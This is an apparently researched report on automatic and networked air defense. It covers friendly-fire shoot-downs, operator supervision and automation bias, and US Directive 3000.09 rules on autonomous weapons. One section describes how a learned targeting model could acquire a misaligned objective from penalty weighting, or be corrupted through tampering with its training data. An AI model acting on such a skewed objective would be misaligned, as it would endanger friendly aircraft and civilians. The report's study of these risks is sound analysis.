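Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait early on March 2, 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command initially reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

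Later reports suggested that the "air defenses" were a Kuwaiti fighter pilot rather than a ground battery. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* summarizes preliminary assessments that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft. In June, three men who claimed to be Iranian pilots told state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters to attack a US Army camp in Kuwait. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports their claim that this intrusion caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

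As of early December 2026, no official investigation findings appear to be public, so it is unknown what the Kuwaiti aircraft's systems indicated, what information the two countries' networks shared, or which safeguard failed. If the preliminary accounts are right, one country's pilot fired on another's aircraft in airspace both were defending. The case would then be relevant to how allies share identification but provide little evidence about automatic ground defenses.

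Another loss came on December 4, when a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft." The pilot ejected and was rescued.

### Too little information, or the wrong information

The Patriot and Tor crews lacked information that others had, which is an argument for networking air defenses. An IBCS command post, which combines data from several radars, could have checked a doubtful track against other measurements. With a working link, the Tor's operator could have learned that an airliner had just taken off.

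*Vincennes* is the best evidence on the other side. The ship had accurate data and a link to other ships, yet someone attached a real IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, and the link reused a track number. More connections create more opportunities for such mismatches. CEC's 2001 stress test involved up to 1,000 tracks. If a network with 1,000 tracks assigned one identity in a thousand wrongly, on average one track at any moment would carry another aircraft's identity, and every unit would receive the error.

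Composite tracks give all CEC units the same track numbers and more accurate positions, which would have reduced some of the confusion of 1988. They would not have stopped the operator from attributing another aircraft's code to the airliner, or made Carlson speak up. He stayed silent partly because he assumed the other ship knew more, and in a larger network more people can make that assumption about one another.

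On balance, the cases support better connections, because isolated crews had no independent way to notice an error, but they don't support firing automatically on whatever label the network supplies. Before *Vincennes* fired, a person could have checked the F-14 label against the recorded height and IFF code, although nobody did so effectively. An automatic system would need a rule to make the same check and hold fire when the evidence conflicts.

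### How near is nearby?

The premise that a mistake harms only what is nearby is also weak. Flight 655 was 15 kilometers from the ship when the missile hit, a small fraction of the range the Navy now gives for the medium-range SM-2. Flight 752 was still close to the airport. Both shoot-downs killed far more people than the military accidents did, because an airliner carries so many.

A short-range weapon can endanger fewer aircraft, but each one may still carry many people. A Phalanx gun's range is so much shorter that it would have posed little danger to either airliner where the plane was hit. Still, a short-range missile launcher beside an airport can be more dangerous than a longer-range one on an empty stretch of sea.

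Aircraft gather around airports, air bases and carriers, which are also the places that local defenses protect. The earlier comparison of weapons by area assumed instead that aircraft are spread evenly. The friendly aircraft lost in 2003 and 2024 were all returning to such protected places. Limiting automatic fire to a small area around a base therefore helps only if the defenders also control who flies there.

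### Five errors and no count of correct decisions

These cases show that trained crews with modern equipment can misjudge whether an aircraft is attacking. They do not show how often this happens, because the public record does not include a count of the aircraft that defenders tracked and correctly left alone.

The Patriot figures come closest. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. But two is a small number, and if such errors happen independently, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. Many of the sorties may also never have come within range of a Patriot, in which case the rate was higher for those that did. The rate might also be different in another war, with different equipment and more enemy aircraft.

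The cases also cannot establish whether automatic fire is safer than human fire. People gave the order to fire in 1988, 2020 and 2024, and apparently in Kuwait too. Patriot in 2003 was the most automated, but the board's public summary does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the people who relied on it. No launcher in the five cases is confirmed to have fired automatically on a distant radar's data, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how often that arrangement would fail.

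A list of mistaken shots also omits the opposite error, failing to fire at a real attacker, so a defense that never fired would have a perfect record. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, and US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. The memory of *Stark* was one factor in Rogers's decision a year later.

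Exercises could supply part of the missing count. A crew could run an automatic system against ordinary air traffic with its launchers disabled and record every aircraft it would have attacked. Exercises had exposed Mode IV's failings before 2003, but the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair, which left the Defense Science Board "puzzled".

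## Whether an operator can supervise a whole network

If software mislabels a friendly aircraft, the last safeguard is a person who notices the mistake and stops the shot. On a lone ship, that person watches one weapon from a few decks away. In a network, a few people in a command post may watch many launchers, most of them out of sight, and rely on the software that made the mistake for nearly everything they know about the targets.

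### From operating a weapon to supervising a computer

Engineers call this job supervisory control. The operator sets goals and watches the computer's reports while the computer runs the weapon. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes it with a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer acts on its suggestion only if the operator approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six, as in Patriot's automatic mode, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the operator.

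Level six differs from level seven only in the time it gives an operator to veto a launch. If an operator needs 15 seconds to understand a track and the software launches after ten, the operator formally has a veto but understands the track too late to use it. A person who supervises several engagements has less time for each. In the earlier example of a ship automatically firing a Sea Sparrow, the crew had at most 52 seconds to stop the launch. Ten such engagements at once would leave a lone supervisor about five seconds for each.

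The supervisor also has to pay attention. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

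More reliable software makes supervision harder. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and an operator sees 200 friendly aircraft in a shift. The operator will see an error about once in 50 shifts, and may conclude from the other 49 shifts that checking is pointless.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). In automatic mode, a supervisor can allow a mistaken shot by not intervening.

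### What Hawley found in Patriot crews

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help in 2004, after Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. He was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation," according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

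The team found that the Army taught the job mainly as a set of routines. The Army's board of inquiry had also criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard." Hawley writes that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

Hawley considers it a myth that more automation requires less expertise. An operator who steps in only when something strange happens needs to understand the system well enough to recognize that it is strange. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Patriot operators moved on from hands-on roles too soon to become proficient. In Hawley's view, a supervised system with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic, even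 if someone is at the console.

Patriot's design also made supervision harder. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more generally that flaws in how armed forces develop and buy software contribute to accidents. It quotes a Navy review of a fatal destroyer collision in 2017. The review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

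The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's labels. But according to Hawley, by 2017 training was not much longer, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's account is an expert's judgment of one weapon, not a measured error rate. He had raised the same concerns in a 1992 working paper, so the account isn't just hindsight. He also warns that the opposite error, distrusting the automation and intervening too often, could cause the defense to fail in a large ballistic missile attack.

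### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured automation bias with a task resembling identification in air defense. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and the pictures hid some of the features. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had been through extensive testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a nine-country survey that used the same task in 2022.

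In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 percent chance. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the AI adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5 versus 4.6 percent), while this made almost no difference to the public.

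This is encouraging evidence that future officers don't simply defer to a machine, although the comparison cannot show that military training made the difference. In the paper, both groups also rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That is weak evidence of distrust, because the figure includes anyone who kept their answer for any reason, such as being confident in it.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, found distrust more directly. Its abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from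 the AI, especially when expected civilian harm was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He does not give the size of the gap, but he reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Participants in the Israeli experiments could avoid a mistaken attack by refusing to approve it. An air defense crew that refuses may let a missile hit the people it is defending, so it has more reason to go along with the machine.

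Other research suggests that whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs. However, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 finding that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

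ARI claims that supervision of automatic weapons "collapses under realistic operational conditions" into rubber-stamping. The experiments neither support nor refute so broad a claim. Kahn and colleagues asked for an answer about every aircraft and did not test errors of omission, which are the main danger when a system fires unless somebody objects. Their measure of automation bias came from the easier rounds. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a laboratory study outside the military, found that people relied more on automated help when the task was difficult. None of these experiments had people watch a quiet screen for hours and then stop one wrong launch among many correct ones.

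### Ten launchers and one shared identity

Sharing tracks changes what the supervisor has to catch. Suppose a friendly aircraft flies within reach of ten launchers. In one arrangement, each launcher's crew identifies it separately and is wrong 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one crew is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent.

In the other arrangement, all ten launchers use one shared identity, which is also wrong 1 percent of the time.

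| | Ten separate identities | One shared identity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one launcher has the wrong label | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two or more have it | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten have it | practically never | 1% |
| Average number with the wrong label | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing is safer for the pilot of this one aircraft, because a single interceptor is enough to destroy it. But when crews identify the aircraft separately, a supervisor who sees nine "friend" labels and one "hostile" has a reason to stop the shot. With a shared identity, ten matching labels look like strong confirmation, although they are copies of one judgment. If that judgment is wrong and the first interceptor misses, the next launcher will fire on the same mistake.

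The wider reach does more harm when one fault affects many aircraft, such as outdated IFF settings across the whole network. Suppose ten friendly aircraft each approach a different launcher. As in the earlier example of one rule for ten sectors, both arrangements have the same average loss, here 0.1 aircraft, but the shared fault endangers all ten aircraft at once.

The best reply to this concern is that combining data may also lower the error rate. If each lost aircraft counts equally, any shared error rate below 1 percent reduces the average loss. But commanders may consider ten losses at once far worse than ten separate ones, because crews can learn from the first of several separate mistakes. If, for example, harm grows with the square of the number of aircraft lost, the average harm is 0.109 with separate identification and 100q with a shared error rate of q. Sharing is then better only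 if q is below 0.109 percent, about one-ninth of the separate rate.

A network may also put more friendly aircraft within reach of each launcher. If it triples their number, the error rate has to fall by another factor of three to compensate.

Whether fusion can achieve this depends on how independent the sensors' errors are. If two sensors are each wrong 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are wrong 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause, such as a silent transponder, both are wrong about 0.108 percent of the time, which barely meets the stricter standard. If half have a common cause, both are wrong about 0.5 percent of the time, half the error rate of one sensor.

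### False data and lost links

A network can receive false data from a faulty sensor, a sensor deceived by an enemy, or an intruder who alters data or software. Authentication can confirm that a message came from a genuine unit and arrived unaltered, but not that the measurement is correct. Messages from the misaligned Iranian radar of 2020 would have passed this check. Even comparing one radar's data with another's fails if an intruder has gained access to the software that compares them.

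A lost link is easier to notice than false data. The most dangerous failure may be partial, where a launcher can still receive orders to fire but not the supervisor's veto. Automatic fire on remote data should therefore require a working two-way connection.

A unit that loses contact could continue under its last instructions, stop firing altogether, or fall back on local defense. Continuing to fire on old shared tracks is dangerous, since an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second can be 15 kilometers from its last reported position after a minute. Stopping altogether would let an enemy disable the defenses by jamming their communications.

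Falling back on local defense avoids both problems for a unit with its own radar and crew. If the unit lost contact, its permission to fire on remote tracks or defend distant places would expire, but it could still defend itself against objects that its own sensors detect. An IBCS launcher cut off from every command post would have to hold fire. An enemy could therefore shrink the defense by cutting links, but could not shut it down everywhere.

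Sheridan's theory of supervisory control began with a similar problem. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so he proposed dividing control between people on the ground and computers on board. An air defense network has much shorter delays but much less time to act, so its designers must decide in advance what each unit may do without its supervisor.

### Learned models in the command software

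A learned model is software whose behavior comes from training data instead of rules that programmers wrote. In a command post, it could classify tracks, predict where missiles are heading or assign interceptors. If every command post ran the same model, a fault in the model, or tampering with it or its training data, would affect every connected weapon. Conventional software can spread a fault just as widely, but engineers can usually trace it to a particular rule. A learned model may fail only in conditions that nobody thought to test, and for reasons that are hard to identify.

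A model can also work as its developers trained it and still have a misaligned objective, one that differs from what commanders want. Suppose the training imposes a penalty M for missing an attacker and F for firing at a friend. The model will learn to fire when the probability p that an object is hostile satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

With equal penalties, the threshold is 50 percent. If developers make the penalty for missing an attacker ten times as large, the threshold drops to about 9 percent, and the model will fire at an object with a 90 percent chance of being friendly. Training simulations with too few friendly aircraft could cause a similar problem by making the model overestimate p. An operator who sees only a "hostile" label would not know how uncertain the classification was.

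There is little public evidence of learned models in air defense. Kahn and colleagues list several military AI decision aids in use, including the US Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta, but none specific to air defense. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also report, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, that aids that recommend targets and rank courses of action are operational. Northrop Grumman has announced plans to add more AI to IBCS, and researchers have proposed using language models to assign interceptors. These sources do not establish whether a learned model labels tracks or orders launches in any air defense network now in service.

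Maven suggests how such a model might change supervision. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A similar reduction in air defense staff would leave far fewer people to notice a fault.

### Ways to limit a shared mistake

Engineers and commanders can reduce their dependence on an alert supervisor. The table compares four ways to do this in two situations: a fault that mislabels ten friendly aircraft across a region, and a real attack by 30 missiles.

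| Remedy | Ten mislabeled friendly aircraft | Thirty attacking missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | The network may fire at all ten | It can fire at all 30 |
| Confirmation by a second sensor | It fires at none, unless the fault affects both sensors | It holds fire on any missile that only one sensor detects |
| Limits on area and duration | It fires only at aircraft inside the area while the permission lasts | It gives up automatic shots outside those limits |
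| A cap of two automatic shots | It fires at two at most | A person must order the shots at the other 28 |
| Local veto | The result depends on whether a crew notices in time | Little changes unless a crew vetoes a correct shot |

Of these, only confirmation makes the identification itself more accurate, but it will also stop some correct shots. If each sensor independently recognizes a real missile 95 percent of the time, both do so only about 90 percent of the time. A second sensor may also be unable to see a low-flying missile. Commanders could require confirmation for aircraft and unfamiliar objects but waive it for a fast, sea-skimming missile close to a ship, because the missile's path is already strong evidence of an attack.

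Limits on the area and duration of automatic fire reduce the risk to friendly aircraft even if nobody notices an error. If air traffic is steady, switching on automatic fire for ten minutes during a raid exposes 1/144 as many friendly aircraft as leaving it on all day. But somebody has to recognize the raid in time to switch on automatic fire.

A Phalanx gun's small magazine limits how much it can fire automatically. A network needs a software cap on the total number of automatic shots, because a cap of two per launcher would still allow 20 from ten launchers. A fixed cap is least useful in a saturation attack, the situation that best justifies automatic fire. One solution is to let an operator authorize another batch of shots with a single decision, after confirming that the first targets were real missiles.

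A local veto can fail, even though it seems the simplest remedy, as Patriot crews found in 2003. After the first mistaken shoot-down, Hawley writes, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the interceptor hit a Navy fighter. A safer design would require a separate order to fire after the launchers are ready.

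The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested. Whoever holds the veto needs both the time and the information to use it. A decision made far away can come too late, while a soldier beside an IBCS launcher may know about a friendly helicopter overhead but has no radar picture of a fighter 60 kilometers away.

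Operators also need practice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes periodic forced reviews, in which operators must examine some cases that the software would otherwise handle alone. An air defense crew could do this during quiet hours by reviewing a sample of ordinary tracks on a copy of the system with no connection to the launchers. Trainers would deliberately mislabel some of the tracks, and commanders could use the share of errors the crew missed to estimate how much protection the crew's veto provides.

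## What US policy and international proposals allow

The main US rule on automatic fire is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. A clause containing the phrase "local defense" exempts some defensive weapons from this review. The meaning of that phrase therefore affects how closely the Pentagon must examine a network that fires automatically across a region.

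The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to changes in the department and the world, and to internal deadlines for reissuing directives.

### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The table compares the Department of Defense text of 2012 with the Department of Defense text of 2023.

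| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt weapons | Human-supervised autonomous weapons | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons |
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Purpose | Local defense against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks | The same |
| Installations | Static defense of manned installations | Static defense of installations with personnel, including networked defense by a weapon located elsewhere |
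| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defense | Onboard defense, networked defense or both |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for defending them | Defense of those deployed on operations |

Some of these changes matter little. The 2023 text replaces "human" with "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. Both the old wording and the new limit to materiel clearly rule out a weapon that aims at soldiers. Neither version settles whether a crewed fighter jet is an acceptable target, though air defenses have always treated such aircraft as equipment to shoot down.

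The important change is the addition of networked defense. Scharre reads this to mean that the weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it defends. The 2023 wording is unambiguous on this point for installations. It is less explicit for ships, but "onboard and/or networked" only makes sense if a weapon on one ship can defend another.

The department kept the word "local", however, and neither the 2012 nor the 2023 glossary defines it. In 2012 readers could infer its meaning from the rest of the clause, which required the weapon to be aboard the defended ship or part of the installation's own static defense. The 2023 revision removed that wording. It also leaves "networked", "time-critical" and "saturation" undefined.

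The word "local" may still rule out some networked defenses, since a lawyer would normally assume that every word in a rule excludes something. That assumption is weaker here because the drafters of an internal policy may have carried over a familiar phrase. The directive's flow chart adds to the doubt by omitting "local". Its test is whether a weapon defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, so an official who relied on the chart could exempt a theater-wide network that the paragraph might not. The paragraph should prevail, since the directive describes the chart only as a help in deciding.

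The clause on uncrewed vehicles also omits "local" and the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it lets an automatic weapon defend a drone boat from farther away, and against a single slow attacker, while the same weapon would have to meet stricter conditions to defend a ship with 300 sailors. Perhaps the drafters expected uncrewed vehicles to operate far from any base, but the directive gives no reason. If armed forces scatter such vehicles across a region, this clause could exempt more of a theater defense than the clause on installations.

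### Which networks the exemption covers

The next table applies both versions to the five arrangements discussed earlier, assuming in each case that an operator supervises the weapon as it fires automatically at missiles.

| Arrangement | Exempt in 2012? | Exempt in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship defends itself on a neighbor's track | Probably, since the weapon is aboard | Yes |
| A ship fires to defend its crewed neighbor | Probably not | Yes, if the defense is local |
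| A land launcher defends a base 100 km away | No | Yes, if the defense is local |
| An uncrewed vessel fires to defend itself | No | Yes, with no requirement that the defense be local |
| A regional command post pairs any launcher with any place | No | Unclear for crewed ships and installations, and doubtful for other places |

The 100-kilometer launcher is the hardest of these to classify. It qualifies if "local" describes only the place under attack. If "local" also limits where firing may endanger people, whether the launcher qualifies depends on where the interceptors fly.

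The exemption also covers only installations and platforms, which limits its use for a regional command post. In US military usage, an installation is normally a base or similar military site, and a city is neither that nor a platform. In the earlier example of three missiles and too few interceptors, the air base would qualify, but the power station and the port might not, so the same software could need senior approval to defend those two. An air defense meant to protect a whole country's population would probably need that approval whatever "local" means.

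The attack must also be either time-critical or a saturation attack. A single supersonic missile that a ship detects at 28 kilometers is clearly time-critical. The case is much less clear for a slower missile that a radar aircraft detects almost 20 minutes before it arrives. A network that gives its crews enough time may therefore lose the exemption for single attackers, but it would keep the exemption for large raids because an attack has to meet only one of the two conditions.

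### What the exemption does not waive

A weapon exempt from review by senior officials must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its use. The services must test it realistically, review its legality and certify that its operators are trained. DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, describes the senior review as "something more" beyond the testing and oversight that every weapon gets.

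Still, the senior review includes a check that is very important for a network, since officials must verify before development begins that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". The department added this check in 2023, and it doesn't apply in that form to weapons exempt from the review. Legal reviewers must still consider civilians, but they mainly assess whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. The same revision let longer-range defenses skip the senior review, even though weapons with a longer reach put bystanders at greater risk.

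Two other provisions make the exemption harder to abuse. The department's acquisition rules must require officials to document their decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption. A commander who received a launcher for the automatic defense of one base could not extend its automatic-fire rule to a whole coast without that approval.

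The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 text drops that exclusion, but a separate section, which the waiver does not mention, still requires a legal review.

#### Time and area

The 2012 directive required weapons to complete engagements within the time that commanders and operators intended. The 2023 version added geographic area.

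The limit on area is harder to guarantee when the launcher is far away. Suppose a commander limits automatic intercepts to a circle of 20 kilometers around a base, and the interceptor needs 97 seconds to arrive from a launcher 100 kilometers away. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 24 kilometers in that time, so it could turn around and leave the circle before the interceptor reaches it. The system would then have to abort the shot or consult the operator. The same aircraft would fly only 2.5 kilometers in the 10 seconds that a ship's Sea Sparrow needed in the earlier example.

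The clause prevents a weapon from wandering beyond its assignment, but it sets no maximum area.

#### When an operator selects the targets

If an operator selects every target, the network is a semi-autonomous weapon system and needs neither the local-defense exemption nor the senior review. This is true even if software fuses the tracks, ranks the threats, picks the launchers and times the shots, and no matter how far apart the sensor, the launcher and the defended place are.

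The directive also allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, so the operator does not have to approve each missile separately. If ten cruise missiles approach together and an operator spends 20 seconds confirming that the group is hostile, the decision averages two seconds per missile. In some large raids, this would let operators keep up without automatic fire.

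The 2012 text left open whether a whole class of target counts as a group, but under the 2023 glossary neither a general class nor a specific type of target does. Northrop Grumman's John Ferko described a rule for IBCS under which all theater ballistic missiles are hostile. That rule covers a class, so if the system launches interceptors under such a rule without further approval, it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

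The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, so a weapon with such a mode doesn't qualify even if crews seldom use it. If the Army intends its crews to use the automatic mode that Northrop Grumman describes, IBCS needs the local-defense exemption or approval from senior officials.

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if the link to the operator failed, but the corresponding clause in the 2023 text omits this requirement. A weapon designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would no longer qualify as semi-autonomous. It would also have trouble qualifying as operator-supervised, because an operator must be able to intervene in such a system. The definitions therefore still discourage such a weapon, but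 the department now states the rule less plainly.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires the systems to be reliable and controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not mention local defense or propose new wording for the exemption.

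The deadline fell on September 3, and no revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the 2023 review as current and its revision as one of several "fashionable remedies" for slow weapons programs. The Pentagon may have finished a version without releasing it, so it did not necessarily miss the deadline. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide to what the rules allow.

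Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also pressed officials to speed up other approvals. In a September 28 memorandum on defenses against drones, he told reviewing officials to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version issued in November requires officials to record each delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

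The memorandum concerns approvals for counter-drone equipment in general, and Vincent does not connect it with Directive 3000.09. But an automatic counter-drone weapon that is exempt from the senior review depends more on the ordinary safety and legal reviews. Delay can be dangerous, since a base without defenses may be hit. However, if only delays and denials are recorded as risks, reviewers have a stronger incentive to avoid those than to avoid approving a faulty weapon too soon.

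### Proposals to change the rules

In a paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new directive should treat targeting software as a weapon. They say officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that does the damage, while the software that commands it increasingly makes the decision. They would apply the directive to any "agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it is inside a munition or directs many of them from elsewhere.

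This fits networked air defense well, because an IBCS launcher only carries out an electronic order. But it may change less there than in drone warfare, because armed forces already describe Aegis as a weapon system even though much of it consists of radars and computers, and a reviewer could treat IBCS and its launchers the same way. Bondar and Mande also suggest covering any agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That could include software that merely fuses tracks, and the Pentagon would then need a way to decide which updates require a full review.

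Their proposal would also leave the meaning of "local" unsettled. If the department counted the command software as an autonomous weapon, it could still exempt it as a local defense. They want US forces to experiment with autonomy now, in training and exercises, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat.

Just Security proposes clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. It points out that a weapon's category can depend on policy as much as on engineering, since some weapons that could choose their own targets need an operator's consent only because their users require it. The same is true of an air defense network that can switch between semi-automatic and automatic modes.

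The glossary's exclusion of whole classes partly answers the earlier concern about how narrow a specific target group must be. A harder case is a group that changes after the operator selects it. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. In air defense, an operator might approve fire at a group of 10 missiles, and two minutes later the network might track 14 objects in the same area, because four more missiles have joined or four friendly aircraft have crossed behind. The directive does not specify whether the approval covers the four additional objects. A cautious rule would limit the approval to the original 10 tracks and require a new decision for any other.

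Wood and Hamilton worry more about timing. Armed forces will want to retrain a learned model with recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next, and a small change in the data can alter the model's behavior. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, mission or targets change substantially, but it does not define how much change is substantial. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review can run alongside development. They admit that this would not fully solve the problem, and advisers who work at a company's discretion could not replace an independent check.

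Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive's safeguards inadequate. The criticism has some merit, since the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the department can waive its senior review or rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress. According to Just Security, US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That argument is reasonable for a directive that covers everything from ship guns to drones, but less convincing for air defense, where the Pentagon has decades of experience and could state, for example, how much time a supervisor needs to decide whether to veto an engagement.

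Congress may supply some of the missing detail. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, human judgment would require a way for people to intervene or stop an engagement, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress also urges Congress to use the annual defense bill for such rules.

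The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This might be its most useful provision for air defense, since no public count exists of how often defenders nearly fire at the wrong aircraft. Another provision would make DOT&E responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. DOT&E already lacks the data to judge the current version of CEC on Aegis ships. These provisions will take effect only if they are in the final bill.

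None of these proposals deals with people who live under the path of the interceptors. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego came closer when he asked what protects civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether adversaries might provoke friendly fire or civilian deaths so that allies would restrict US bases and overflights. A mistaken automatic shot from a launcher in an allied country could kill people and cause the network to lose that site.

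### Limits on area, duration and target in international proposals

The directive binds only the US military. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed international rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also allow their use only where no civilians are nearby and require effective human supervision.

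A Phalanx gun on a warship in an empty sea would satisfy most of these conditions, because missiles are military objects by nature, the gun's range limits the area, and its magazine limits the number of shots. A theater defense against missiles would also satisfy the condition about targets, but it would have trouble with the condition about civilians, because airliners often share the sky. Commanders could meet that condition by closing the airspace over a base during a raid, but they could seldom close it over a whole region throughout a war. It is also unclear whether the ban on targeting people permits automatic fire at crewed aircraft.

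Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 a group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and how long, where and on what scale it can operate. The recommendation is not binding, and each state decides when a limit is necessary.

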